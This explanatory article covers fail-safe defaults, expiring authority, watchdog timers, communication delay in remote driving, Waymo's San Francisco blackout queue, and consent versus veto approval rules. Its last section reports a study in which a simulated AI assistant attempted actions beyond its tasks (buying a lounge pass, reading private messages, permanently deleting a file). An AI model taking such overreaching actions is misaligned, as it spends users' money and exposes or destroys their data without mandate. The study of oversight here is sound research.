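# Communications delay and predefined safe states: how expiring authority and fail-safe defaults work in automated systems

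## What are a safe state, a fail-safe default and an authority that expires?

Expiring authority and predefined safe states are ways to control automated machines and software when the people responsible cannot see what is happening or cannot respond in time. Those people permit the system to act for a limited period. They also decide beforehand whether it will stop, return to base, refuse further requests or carry on in a reduced way if nobody renews the permission. Railway engineers built an early version in the 1870s, and the engineering association IEEE (2024) now has a standard, IEEE 7009, for fail-safe design in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems.

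Communication can be delayed because a spacecraft is minutes away by radio, a driverless car has lost its connection, or a supervisor is busy or asleep. In each case, the automated system does not receive a message when it expects one. Designs that cope with this usually combine a limited grant of authority, a monitor that checks whether someone has renewed the grant, and a predefined state that the system enters if nobody has.

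### The grant: a hotel key card

Authority here means permission to take specific actions, limited by time, place, purpose or number of uses. In many hotels, the front desk writes a checkout time onto the guest's key card, and the room lock compares that time with its own clock. After that time, the card no longer opens the door. Staff don't have to find the guest to end access, and the lock doesn't need a connection to the front desk.

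Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, says a credential expires when it ceases to be valid because it has outlived its assigned lifetime. To revoke a credential, somebody has to send an order withdrawing the permission, and the order has to arrive. Expiry works even when the link is down, but it is slower. If a card valid until noon is lost, it keeps working until then unless the desk can reach the lock some other way. A lease is an authority granted for a fixed term, which its holder must renew or give up.

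### The monitor: a dead-man's handle

Electric trains had no fireman, so the driver was alone in the cab, and the train would keep running if the driver collapsed. How It Works' *What is the dead man's handle?* describes the early remedy, a flat sprung knob on top of the controller handle, held down by the weight of the driver's hand. If the hand came off for any reason, the device cut the current and applied the brakes. In effect, the driver continuously renewed the train's authority to move.

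A slumped body can hold a knob down too, so later devices require a repeated action. *Questions raised on the design of the "dead-man" device installed on trams* (Foot and Doniol-Shaw, 2008) studies French trams on which the driver may hold a button for at most 15 seconds or release it for at most 4. A buzzer sounds two seconds before either limit, and the emergency brake comes on if the limit is reached. *System Analysis on Driver Monitoring System for Mainline Railway* (Mok, 2024) reports that British mainline trains allow 60 seconds without activity and about 5 more to respond to a warning. At 125 miles per hour, a train covers about 3.6 kilometres in that time.

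All these devices use pressure or button presses to infer that the driver is awake and paying attention, and this indirect check can fail. In 2016, a tram crash in Croydon, south London, killed seven people. According to Mok, the driver had lost awareness but there was still downward pressure on the controller, so the dead-man device did not stop the tram. Mok also describes two coal-train drivers in Australia who disabled their vigilance device and read a newspaper.

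It is hard to establish how often the devices save anyone. None of the operators Foot and Doniol-Shaw met could recall a case in which one had improved safety, and a French database of tram accidents, set up in 2004, recorded no such case. Drivers seldom collapse at the controls, so a few years of records might well contain no cases even if the devices work perfectly. But the manufacturer of the newest tram in the study had taken its time limits from another maker's certified vehicle, and nobody had tested them for the new cab. The harm to drivers was easier to see. On an earlier design, drivers who had to keep gripping a combined throttle and dead-man control developed disorders of the hand, wrist, arm and shoulder.

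Electronic systems do the same job with messages. A heartbeat is a regular message whose only purpose is to show that the sender and the link are working. A watchdog timer is a countdown that triggers a set response unless something resets it in time. When the two are combined, each heartbeat restarts the countdown, which runs out if the next heartbeat doesn't arrive in time. Watchdogs also work inside a single computer. The program resets a hardware counter on each pass through its main loop. If the program hangs, the counter runs down and the hardware restarts the processor.

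IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems* lists communication watchdogs among the ways to contain a fault, so that the whole system can reach a safe state after one subsystem stops sending messages. A simple watchdog detects only missing messages, so it will pass a subsystem that sends wrong figures on time. It will also pass one whose heartbeat comes from a separate piece of code that keeps running after the main program has frozen. This is much the same failure as at Croydon, where the driver's hand still pressed the controller.

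### The state fixed in advance: an air brake

In George Westinghouse's first air brake, of 1869, the locomotive sent compressed air down a pipe to push the brake shoes against the wheels. If a hose burst, the air escaped and the brakes didn't work. In his automatic brake of 1872, a loss of pressure applied the brakes instead. Historical Marker Project's *Railroad Brakes* describes the parts: a compressor on the locomotive, a brake pipe running under every car, flexible hoses between the cars, and a reservoir of air on each car. Full pressure in the pipe keeps the brakes off. When the pressure falls, a valve on each car lets air from that car's reservoir into the brake cylinder, which applies the brakes.

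The driver brakes by letting air out of the pipe. A burst hose or a parted coupling also lets air out, so either one stops the entire train, as ASME's *#273 Westinghouse Automatic Air Brake* explains. No component has to detect the fault or send a command. Each car already carries the energy needed to stop it, and because ordinary braking uses the same valves, every normal stop also tests the emergency brake.

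### "Safe" in the functional-safety standards

A stopped train is usually safe, and for a long time engineers needed no broader definition of a safe state. Standards need one that also covers chemical plants and cars. Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with control systems whose failure could hurt someone. Its general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and ISO 26262 is the counterpart for road vehicles.

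In a draft of the definitions for IEC 61508, IEC (1997) describes a safe state as the state of the equipment under control "when safety is achieved". It defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk", and harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, whether direct or through damage to property or the environment. A revised edition of the standard followed in 2010. FAME's *Safe state* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded vocabulary for automated driving, reproduces the ISO 26262 definition: an operating mode, in case of a failure, "without an unreasonable level of risk". Only the automotive definition refers to a failure, but under both, a safe state can still carry risk if the risk is low enough.

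Somebody has to decide how low that is. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, objects that the standard leaves this to "the current values of society". When he wrote, more than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads and people went on driving, so by the definition the roads were safe. The objection seems right, at least in that a designer cannot derive a safe state from the standard alone and has to add a judgement about risk. The IEC's own vocabulary partly supports this: a note in Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2015) leaves the safe conditions to be defined for the particular application.

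According to two further notes in the IEC draft, equipment may have to pass through several intermediate safe states before reaching the final one, and some safe states last only while something keeps controlling the equipment. A hovering drone, for example, is safe only as long as its motors and software keep working. IADC's *Safe State*, an entry in the drilling contractors' lexicon, repeats a third note from a later ISO report that a state that is safe with regard to one hazard may make another more likely. In that case, designers should limit how often the protection against the first hazard trips when there is no danger, because each false trip puts the equipment into the safe state and may add to the second risk.

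### "Safe" in computer security

In general engineering use, a fail-safe default is what a system does when a component, a link or an answer is missing. The phrase has a narrower meaning in computer security. In their 1975 tutorial paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for protecting stored information from unauthorised use. One of these, "fail-safe defaults", is that designers should base access decisions "on permission rather than exclusion", an idea they credit to E. Glaser in 1965. The system denies access by default and grants it only when it finds a reason to.

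Their argument depends on which mistakes people notice. If an office lists the people who may open a file and accidentally leaves out an employee, she cannot do her work and complains the same morning. If the office instead lists the people who may not open it and leaves out an intruder, he has no reason to complain, and the error may stand for years. A mechanism based on permission tends to fail by refusing access, so someone soon finds the fault. This reasoning holds where a wrong refusal causes little more than annoyance. It does not help where a refusal could injure someone, which is the main concern of functional safety.

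Functional safety protects people from the machine, while Saltzer and Schroeder are concerned with protecting information from its users. Shirey's glossary gives "fail-safe" two definitions and labels them "opposing design alternatives". In one, a failing system prevents damage to data, property and life but may let security lapse. In the other, which Shirey prefers to call "fail-secure", the system stays secure but the failure may still do damage. He advises writers of Internet standards not to use "fail-safe" without defining it.

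In a power cut, an electric lock on a records room can force a choice between safety and security. If the lock releases, a person inside can get out, but a thief can get in. If it holds, the records are secure, but the person is trapped. Sometimes a designer can meet both demands. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which people inside can open but outsiders cannot. This works because the two demands apply to opposite sides of the door. The designer of a pipe valve can't separate the demands this way.

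### Fail-closed, fail-open and fail-operational

Because "safe" is ambiguous, engineers often describe what a control does on failure instead. A fail-closed control blocks the action when something fails, as when a card terminal declines a sale because it cannot reach the bank. A fail-open control allows it. For example, a magnetic lock on a fire exit needs power to hold the door shut, so a power cut releases it.

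"Closed" has opposite meanings for valves and electrical circuits. A closed valve stops the flow, while a closed circuit lets current through, so a relay whose contacts have "failed closed" is still conducting. Access control uses the word as it is used for valves, so a firewall that fails closed blocks traffic. Neither failing open nor failing closed is safe in every system. When the control signal disappears, the gas valve on a boiler should close, but the valve that admits cooling water to a hot reactor vessel should normally open.

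Some systems are fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a failure because stopping would be dangerous. In an airliner, for example, if one flight-control computer fails, another takes over. Factory machinery has traditionally shut down instead. *Fault tolerance*, published by the safety-controls maker Pilz, describes removing power as the usual safe state but warns that a hard stop may create further hazards. The German manufacturers' association ZVEI proposes letting a machine with a defined fault keep running in a degraded condition for a limited time. Both Pilz and ZVEI have a commercial interest in machines that stop less often, but the warning about hard stops is still valid.

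### The condition a safe state has to meet

Whichever default the designers choose, the system must be able to reach it without help, and the state must remain tolerable for as long as help may take to arrive.

Under the first requirement, a drone cannot rely on a route home that its operator has to transmit after the link has failed. Handing control back to a person is a common choice, but according to the University of York's *Defining safe system response to changes*, it may be the safest response to some changes and an unsafe response to others. If nobody is answering, a handover does not help. Designers also cannot assume that the system will need its default only under the conditions they planned for. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) ask developers to show that an autonomous system stays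 sufficiently safe outside its intended operating context, including during unplanned excursions.

The second requirement is *D* ≥ *H*, where *D* is how long the state stays tolerable and *H* is the longest plausible wait for help, not the usual one. *D* can be limited because batteries run down and compressed air leaks. In July 2013 a parked oil train at Nantes, Quebec, was held partly by locomotive brakes whose air, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, came from an engine left idling. Firefighters called to a fire on the locomotive switched the engine off. The air leaked away, the train rolled about seven miles downhill into Lac-Mégantic, and 47 people died.

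## How can a system act before its operators have seen its state?

A system starts waiting for help before its operators know it needs any. When a driverless car comes to a fallen tree, it has to detect the tree and send pictures to a remote operator, who may be busy with another car. The operator then has to decide what to do and send back an answer. Meanwhile the car is still moving, or standing in the road, and other traffic moves around it. The scene has already changed by the time the operator sees it, and it will change again before the answer arrives.

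### The delay as a sum

For one exchange between a machine and its supervisor, the total delay *T* is

*T* = *s* + *u* + *q* + *p* + *r* + *x*

Here *s* is the time the sensors and onboard computer need to produce a picture, *u* is the time to send it to the operator, and *q* is the wait for a free operator. The operator takes time *p* to decide, the answer takes *r* to return, and the machine takes *x* to carry it out.

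Which part of the delay matters most depends on the system. Radio signals from the Cassini spacecraft at Saturn took more than an hour to reach Earth, so transmission time outweighed almost everything else. Mobile networks are far quicker, but their delays vary. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) cites urban driving tests in the United States in which 4G LTE averaged 82 milliseconds, and a 2025 OECD study that recorded up to 358 milliseconds. The machinery adds its own delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports a road test of remote driving in which the network and steering system together took up to 750 milliseconds to turn the wheels as commanded. The researchers considered the car safe to operate only below 20 kilometres an hour.

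"Latency" can mean any part of this sum. Network engineers usually mean *u* or *r*, while a passenger in a stopped car experiences all of *T*.

### State age and approval latency

State age is the time since the information an operator is looking at was true. For a live image that has just appeared on the screen, it is *s* + *u*. Approval latency is the time from the system's request until the human's answer takes effect, or *u* + *q* + *p* + *r* + *x*. Two systems with the same approval latency can have very different state ages if one sends a single photograph with its request and the other streams video.

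If the car sends a photograph, it is already *s* old when it leaves. The approval latency adds to that age, so the answer takes effect *T* after the photograph was taken. With live video, the operator can judge from a newer picture, so time in the queue no longer adds to the age of the information, although the car still stands there for the whole wait.

Suppose that sensing and execution take 0.1 seconds each, transmission takes 0.2 seconds each way, the request waits 5 seconds in a queue and the operator takes 4 seconds to decide. The total delay is 9.6 seconds. If the operator approves a gap in traffic from a photograph, the photograph shows the road as it was 9.6 seconds before the car moves. In that time, another car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 133 metres. If the operator instead watches live video until pressing the button, the delay is only 0.6 seconds, in which the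 other car covers about 8 metres.

### Experiments with delayed control

In the early 1960s, Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell at MIT studied remote manipulators, mechanical arms that copy a person's hand movements at a distance. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (1963), they timed a simple task with a delay between hand and arm, and found that in some circumstances they could predict the completion time from measurements that did not depend on the delay. In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1965), Ferrell also tested more complex tasks and reported that most operators, without instruction, began to "move and wait", stopping after each movement until the picture caught up.

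Pausing is a sensible response to the delay, because an operator who keeps moving sees errors that an earlier movement has already corrected, corrects them again and overshoots. The added time is easy to estimate, since each pause lasts roughly as long as the delay. For example, a task that takes 20 seconds without delay and needs eight pauses would take about 44 seconds with a three-second delay.

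Moving and then waiting works if the rest of the scene stays still, like a block on a laboratory bench. A driver in traffic cannot stop after every turn of the wheel, and the other cars would keep moving if she did. Later researchers therefore asked how much delay people can handle while they keep driving.

A 2019 simulator study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues is the usual source for a limit of about 300 milliseconds on delay in remote driving. It tested 28 participants with added delays of 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds. According to a summary by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, 150 milliseconds made no significant difference, while 300 clearly impaired driving in difficult tasks, such as a course marked out with cones, but was often tolerable in simple or slow manoeuvres. In a talk the same year, *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks*, Neumeier subtracted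 50 milliseconds for sensors and actuators from the 300, leaving 250 for the network.

Two later experiments found a loss of performance in roughly the same range. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten people steer a simulated robot with a joystick while the commands arrived up to 500 milliseconds late. Speed and accuracy first fell significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. The participants' brain activity changed earlier, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, which suggests that they were working harder before their driving got worse. Chen and colleagues propose a maximum delay of 400 milliseconds, partly because speed and brain activity stopped changing significantly beyond it. That limit seems generous, because driving was already worse at 300 milliseconds and the levelling-off may only mean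 that people had run out of ways to compensate.

Lim, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System*, tested longer delays, up to 900 milliseconds, in 700 runs by 20 drivers through a simulated double lane change. They also put the threshold at 300 milliseconds. Above it, drivers hit more cones, and their average deviation from the path was about a quarter larger at 400 milliseconds and nearly four times as large at 900. The threshold is less sharp than it sounds, though, because in pairwise tests the deviation differed significantly from the no-delay condition only at 500 milliseconds and above. Drivers slowed down as the delay grew to 300 milliseconds but went faster at the longest delays. Lim and colleagues interpret the faster driving as putting arrival ahead of safety, but drivers who had lost control might produce the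 same figures.

The results of Trautmannsheimer and colleagues are harder to reconcile with a limit of 300 milliseconds. They added 100 or 300 milliseconds of delay to a driving simulator used by 25 people, then measured the simulator's own delay at about 413 milliseconds from camera to screen, which brought the total to roughly 500 to 700. Performance got only modestly worse, although the operators' workload rose. With reasonably good video, the average speed at the longest delay stayed within two kilometres an hour of the best case. Nobody drove without delay, so the experiment cannot show how much the first 413 milliseconds had worsened their performance.

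All of these were simulator studies with at most 28 people, and Lim and colleagues recruited only drivers in their twenties and thirties. Together, the studies suggest that someone steering a car remotely through a difficult manoeuvre is likely to have trouble at a delay of 300 milliseconds. They don't establish a point at which remote driving suddenly becomes unsafe, and a limit is of little use to a designer unless it specifies which parts of the total delay it includes.

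### What seven companies told a US senator

Most driverless-car companies use remote assistance, in which the car drives itself and a person answers its questions rather than steering it remotely. The car might ask, for example, whether a lane is closed or which way to go around an obstacle. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how long it takes from a car's request until a person begins to deal with it (*u* + *q* in the notation used here), and from that person's intervention until the car carries out the instruction (*r* + *x*).

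The answers that Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* collects are mostly about transmission alone:

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | none given | none given |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | none published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | none published |
| Tesla | none given | none given |
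| Waymo | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from the Philippines | none published |
| Zoox | none published | 333 ms |

All seven refused to disclose how often their cars need assistance. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, also declined to give a latency. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*, replied that a missing answer should not affect safety, because the truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla did not address the question in its letter. Its omission is more serious because it is the only one of the seven that permits its operators to take over and drive, as a last resort and at up to 10 miles an hour. The experiments on remote steering apply directly here. At 10 miles an hour, a car moves about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

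The other companies' figures are less alarming than Markey's report suggests. The report warns that May Mobility's 500 milliseconds and Zoox's 333 may be too slow, but it acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance. Its 300-millisecond benchmark comes from Neumeier's study of people steering. A person confirming that a road is closed does not need to react that quickly, provided the car can stay safe without help in the meantime.

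The companies rely on that proviso. Zoox and Waymo both told Markey that their cars check advice against current conditions and reject it if it is unsafe. However, the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection contributed but offers no evidence that it did.

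Waymo was also the only company to distinguish clearly between transmission time and total response time. According to its letter to Markey, advice arrives on average "a matter of seconds" after a request. Two-way transmission takes about 0.3 seconds of that with an agent in the United States and 0.5 with one in the Philippines. Moving every agent to the United States would therefore save only about 0.2 seconds per request. Most of the delay comes from waiting for an agent and from the time the agent needs to understand the scene. The wait for an agent can grow much longer, and none of the seven companies published a worst case for it.

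### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

On that Saturday, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's first account of the day, says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. In some cases, however, a car sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that a car waits until an agent deals with such a request.

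Traffic signals began to fail around noon, and for several hours the cars drove without notable difficulty. At about 3 PM Waymo started to recall some of them because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 PM confirmation requests rose far above normal. Agents took longer to reply, and some cars stood still at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

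Nearly an hour passed between the surge and the suspension. At a March 2026 city hearing reported by The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's representatives said that they had wanted passengers to finish their trips and that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Some cars stopped more than once, so the figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis given by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts stops rather than cars. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, and has not published how many came from the backlog. In more than 96 per cent of all the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases.

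According to SFCTA, Waymo's cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency-services hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The hotline was meant to help responders deal with stuck cars, but the blackout had overloaded it too.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a regulatory conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo's representative declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets. The company filed both three weeks later. In March it still would not tell the city how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many cars it runs for each remote agent.

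Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Before Waymo published its own explanation, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered several in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, including that the cars had lost their connection or had rejected the advice they received. He also suspected that companies in this industry are poor at sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which could make delays spiral. Waymo's account supports this last explanation. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, which would make a queue less efficient because answering the car behind achieves nothing until an agent answers the car in front.

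Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the connections failed, so a heartbeat between car and control centre would presumably have kept arriving on time while the car waited for an answer. A designer needs a separate timer on the request to detect this kind of delay.

### How a queue grows

Waymo has not published how many requests its agents received that evening. It told Markey that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. The other numbers in this example are illustrative.

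If each agent takes 20 seconds to answer a request, 70 agents can answer 210 a minute. At 150 requests a minute, they keep up. If a blackout raises the rate to 300 a minute for ten minutes, the backlog grows by 90 a minute and reaches 900 requests. The last car to join the queue then waits 900 ÷ 210 minutes, or about 4 minutes and 17 seconds, which is more than 800 times the 0.3 seconds its messages spend in transit.

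In general, if requests arrive at a rate *a* that is higher than the capacity *c*, the wait after a time *t* is

*q* = (*a* − *c*)*t* ÷ *c*

so it keeps growing for as long as the surge lasts. After an hour at the same rate, a newly arrived car would wait almost 26 minutes. The backlog also outlasts its cause. When requests fall back to 150 a minute after the ten-minute surge, the agents have capacity for only 60 extra a minute, and they need another 15 minutes to clear the 900.

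The real limit may have been lower, because Waymo sends each request only to agents with the right certification, and not all 70 could necessarily answer a question about a dark signal. The company also told Markey that its cars resolve a "vast majority" of requests on their own before an agent replies, so on an ordinary day most requests take little of an agent's time. But when a car waits at a dark junction for confirmation, its request stays in the queue until an agent handles it.

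Average demand is a poor guide to staffing for such an event. If cars ran into trouble independently, their requests would mostly even out. With an average of 150 a minute, the ordinary random variation (for independent arrivals, the square root of the average) would be about 12 either way. A rate of 210 would exceed the average by almost five times that amount, so a manager who looked only at normal days would conclude that 70 agents were plenty. In a blackout the requests are correlated, because hundreds of cars send the same request when one substation fails. Waymo told Markey that it plans its staffing by city, time of day and expected trips and mileage, none of which would predict a substation fire.

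Smaller fleets are less exposed to this problem, because 70 agents could easily handle simultaneous requests from a few dozen cars. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment, "out of an abundance of caution", and that they had worked in smaller outages. It kept the same rule as its fleet grew.

Waymo's remedy is mainly to reduce the number of requests its cars send to remote staff. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and staff can mark a region as blacked out so that the cars there have that information. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Waymo's Chinmay Jain telling the March hearing that, in a regional outage, cars at dark lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". In the example above, eliminating 30 per cent of the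 requests would stop the queue from growing. Doing so by adding staff would take 100 agents instead of 70, and the extra 30 would have little to do on most days.

The change replaces hundreds of separate approvals with one decision about a whole region, made before the cars reach the junctions. It also removes a human check at each junction. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars can usually manage without that check, but Waymo declined to tell Markey how often an agent's input changes what a car does. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how much the confirmations improved safety.

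## If no answer comes, should the system act or wait?

A Waymo car that waits at a junction where the traffic lights are out until a remote agent confirms that it may go is following a consent rule, because it acts only if a person says yes. Waymo could instead have chosen a veto rule, under which the car announces that it is about to cross and goes after 20 seconds unless an agent says no. On the evening of the San Francisco blackout, a veto rule would have stopped the queue for agents from delaying the cars, but many of them would have crossed without the human check that Waymo had thought necessary.

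Aviation researchers call the two designs management by consent and management by exception. In both, the system proposes an action and a person can stop it. If the person doesn't answer, the system waits under management by consent and acts under management by exception. That is the only difference, so a designer who tests them with an attentive operator and a working link may not notice it.

### Neighbours on the scale of automation

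Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 review of the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, introduced a ten-level scale for dividing decisions between a person and a computer. The scale is still in use. At level 1 the person makes the whole decision. At levels 2 to 4 the computer works out the options and, at the higher of these levels, recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person time to stop it before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts first and has less and less obligation to report afterwards.

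Consent is level 5 and veto is level 6. The operator's screen can be identical in both, with the same description of the action and the same two buttons, yet a failure of the link has opposite results:

| What happens | Consent (level 5) | Veto (level 6) |
|---|---|---|
| The operator answers yes | Acts | Acts |
| The operator answers no | Does not act | Does not act |
| The operator is busy or asleep | Does not act | Acts |
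| The request never arrives | Does not act | Acts |
| The operator answers yes, but the answer is lost | Does not act | Acts |
| The operator answers no, but the answer is lost | Does not act | Acts |

In the last row, the operator's refusal is lost, so a veto system does what she has just forbidden, and she may believe she stopped it. In a consent system, a lost answer can at worst delay an action she approved.

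A designer can make a veto safer by having the system distinguish between an operator who hasn't responded and a link that has failed. The operator's console can send an automatic receipt when the request appears on the screen, and the countdown can start only when the machine gets that receipt. If the machine must also keep receiving a heartbeat signal from the console until it acts, a broken link cancels the action. The system then acts without a reply only when the link is working and the operator hasn't objected, but neither measure helps if she is asleep.

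### A rule for acting on silence

Whether a system should act without an answer depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Let *p* be the chance that the action is right, *b* the benefit if it is, *h* the harm if it is wrong, and *c* the cost of waiting. The system should act on silence only if

*p·b* − (1 − *p*)·*h* > −*c*

The left side is the average result of acting, and the right side is the result of doing nothing.

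Suppose an action is right with probability *p* = 0.99, a right action gains *b* = 10, and waiting loses *c* = 5, with gains and losses in the same unit, such as dollars. If a wrong action does 5,000 of harm, acting is worth 9.9 − 50 = −40.1 on average. Waiting is worth −5, so the system should wait. If the harm is only 500, acting is worth 9.9 − 5 = 4.9, so the system should act. Acting and waiting are worth the same when the harm is 1,490. The system is right 99 times out of 100 in both cases, so its accuracy alone is not enough to decide whether it should be designed to act or wait.

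The rule can also give the accuracy that a system needs before it may act on silence:

*p* > (*h* − *c*) ÷ (*h* + *b*)

With a harm of 500, the threshold is about 0.971. With a harm of 5,000, it is about 0.997. The machine already achieves 0.99, but to meet the higher threshold it would have to make fewer than a third as many mistakes, and testers would have to demonstrate that it does. After *n* independent trials without a mistake, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below roughly 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that the machine meets the higher threshold would therefore take about 1,000 flawless trials in realistic conditions.

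### What the rule leaves out

The largest practical difficulty is that *p* may be lower when nobody answers than on an ordinary day. In San Francisco, the power failure that darkened the signals also produced the queue for agents. In war, an enemy may cut off communications on purpose. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the US military's policy on autonomous weapons lists degraded communications among the possible causes of failure, alongside jamming and spoofing (feeding a system false signals). A designer who estimates *p* from tests with a good connection will probably overestimate it for cases when the rule applies.

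The rule also treats waiting as giving up the entire benefit, but often the answer is only late. If a perfect reviewer eventually approves every right action and refuses every wrong one, waiting is worth *p·b* − *c*, and acting at once is better only if (1 − *p*)·*h* is less than *c*. In the example with a harm of 500, both sides equal 5, so a clear case for acting becomes a tie. Real reviewers make mistakes and some answers never come, which strengthens the case for acting. The choice therefore depends largely on whether the designer expects a minute's delay or a permanent loss of contact.

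This is also why irreversibility matters. A system that waits can usually act later, whereas one that has deleted the only copy of a file cannot restore it. Average losses don't reflect this difference, because a 1 per cent chance of losing 5,000 has the same average as a certain loss of 50. An organisation can reasonably use averages if it makes thousands of small, independent decisions, but not if one mistake would ruin it, or if all its machines run the same software and would make the same mistake at the same time. The people who bear *h* are also often not those who receive *b*. A company saves money when its cars don't wait, while other road users are exposed to most of the added risk.

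The rule is still useful because it requires a designer to write down a figure for harm. A designer who cannot put an upper limit on the harm has a good reason to choose consent.

### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Consent protects anyone only if the person refuses the wrong actions. In a 2002 experiment, Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper had twelve people supervise one, two or four simulated drones by manual control, by consent and by veto. The software's advice was always correct for some participants and correct 95 per cent of the time for the others. Consent had some clear performance advantages over manual control and veto, but its effects on workload and trust varied with the other conditions. The experiment is weak evidence for consent because it divided only twelve people between two versions of the software.

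*Automation management strategies* (Olson and Sarter, 2000) surveyed 206 airline pilots and found that they, too, strongly favoured automation that needs their explicit consent, mostly because they wanted to stay in control. Automation had surprised 78.2 per cent of them at some point, which gave them some reason for caution. When time was short, they were busy or the task was not critical, their preference shifted towards automation that acts unless they veto it. A survey can't establish whether the pilots judged their own abilities correctly, and the same researchers' next study suggests that many did not.

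*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) describes a study in which 30 Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict, in which either the instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation carried out a sound instruction wrongly. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They did worst when the automation was at fault, and they were most likely to miss a problem when the automation did more than they expected.

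*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) suggests that pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check that the instruments they expect to change have changed, instead of scanning all of them. For example, when a pilot selects a different runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude restrictions for the descent. Pilots often don't check for this because they didn't request it. In one simulator study, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar numbers.

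These weaknesses affect a veto at least as much, because the operator has to notice the problem before time runs out. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, entered the wrong code for a radio beacon, and the aircraft turned almost completely around in mountainous country. According to Olson, the crew took almost a minute to realise that they were off course, and the aircraft later hit a mountain. The crew had given the command themselves, so this was not a veto system. But if the computer had announced the turn and allowed 20 seconds for an objection, their silence would not have meant that they agreed.

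### The study of 113 people supervising a simulated agent

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested consent on people with no software background. The 113 participants supervised a simulated AI assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading the user's private messages, or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

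One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. For another 44, an AI model allowed eight necessary actions and referred the remaining ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The last 35 set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

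| Group | Requests per person | Overreaching actions people approved when asked | Share of all overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 18 | 96 of 238 (40%) | 60% |
| Review by a model first | 10 | 142 of 308 (46%) | 54% |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 133 of 199 (67%) | 40% |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection because participants usually said yes when asked, not because they had written careless permissions. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put most decisions off until the request arrived. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had explicitly approved 133, and 15 ran automatically. Across all three groups, people approved almost exactly half of the overreaching actions that the assistant asked about.

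The approval rates aren't directly comparable, because people in the standing-rules group saw a request only if they had chosen "ask" for that category. Yan also counted an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't call for it, even if the participant would have welcomed it. All 31 people in the standing-rules group who were asked about a call to the airport to confirm the flight said yes, and some may simply have thought it was a good idea. The permanent deletions are harder to explain that way, although no real files or money were at stake and the whole session took about 11 minutes.

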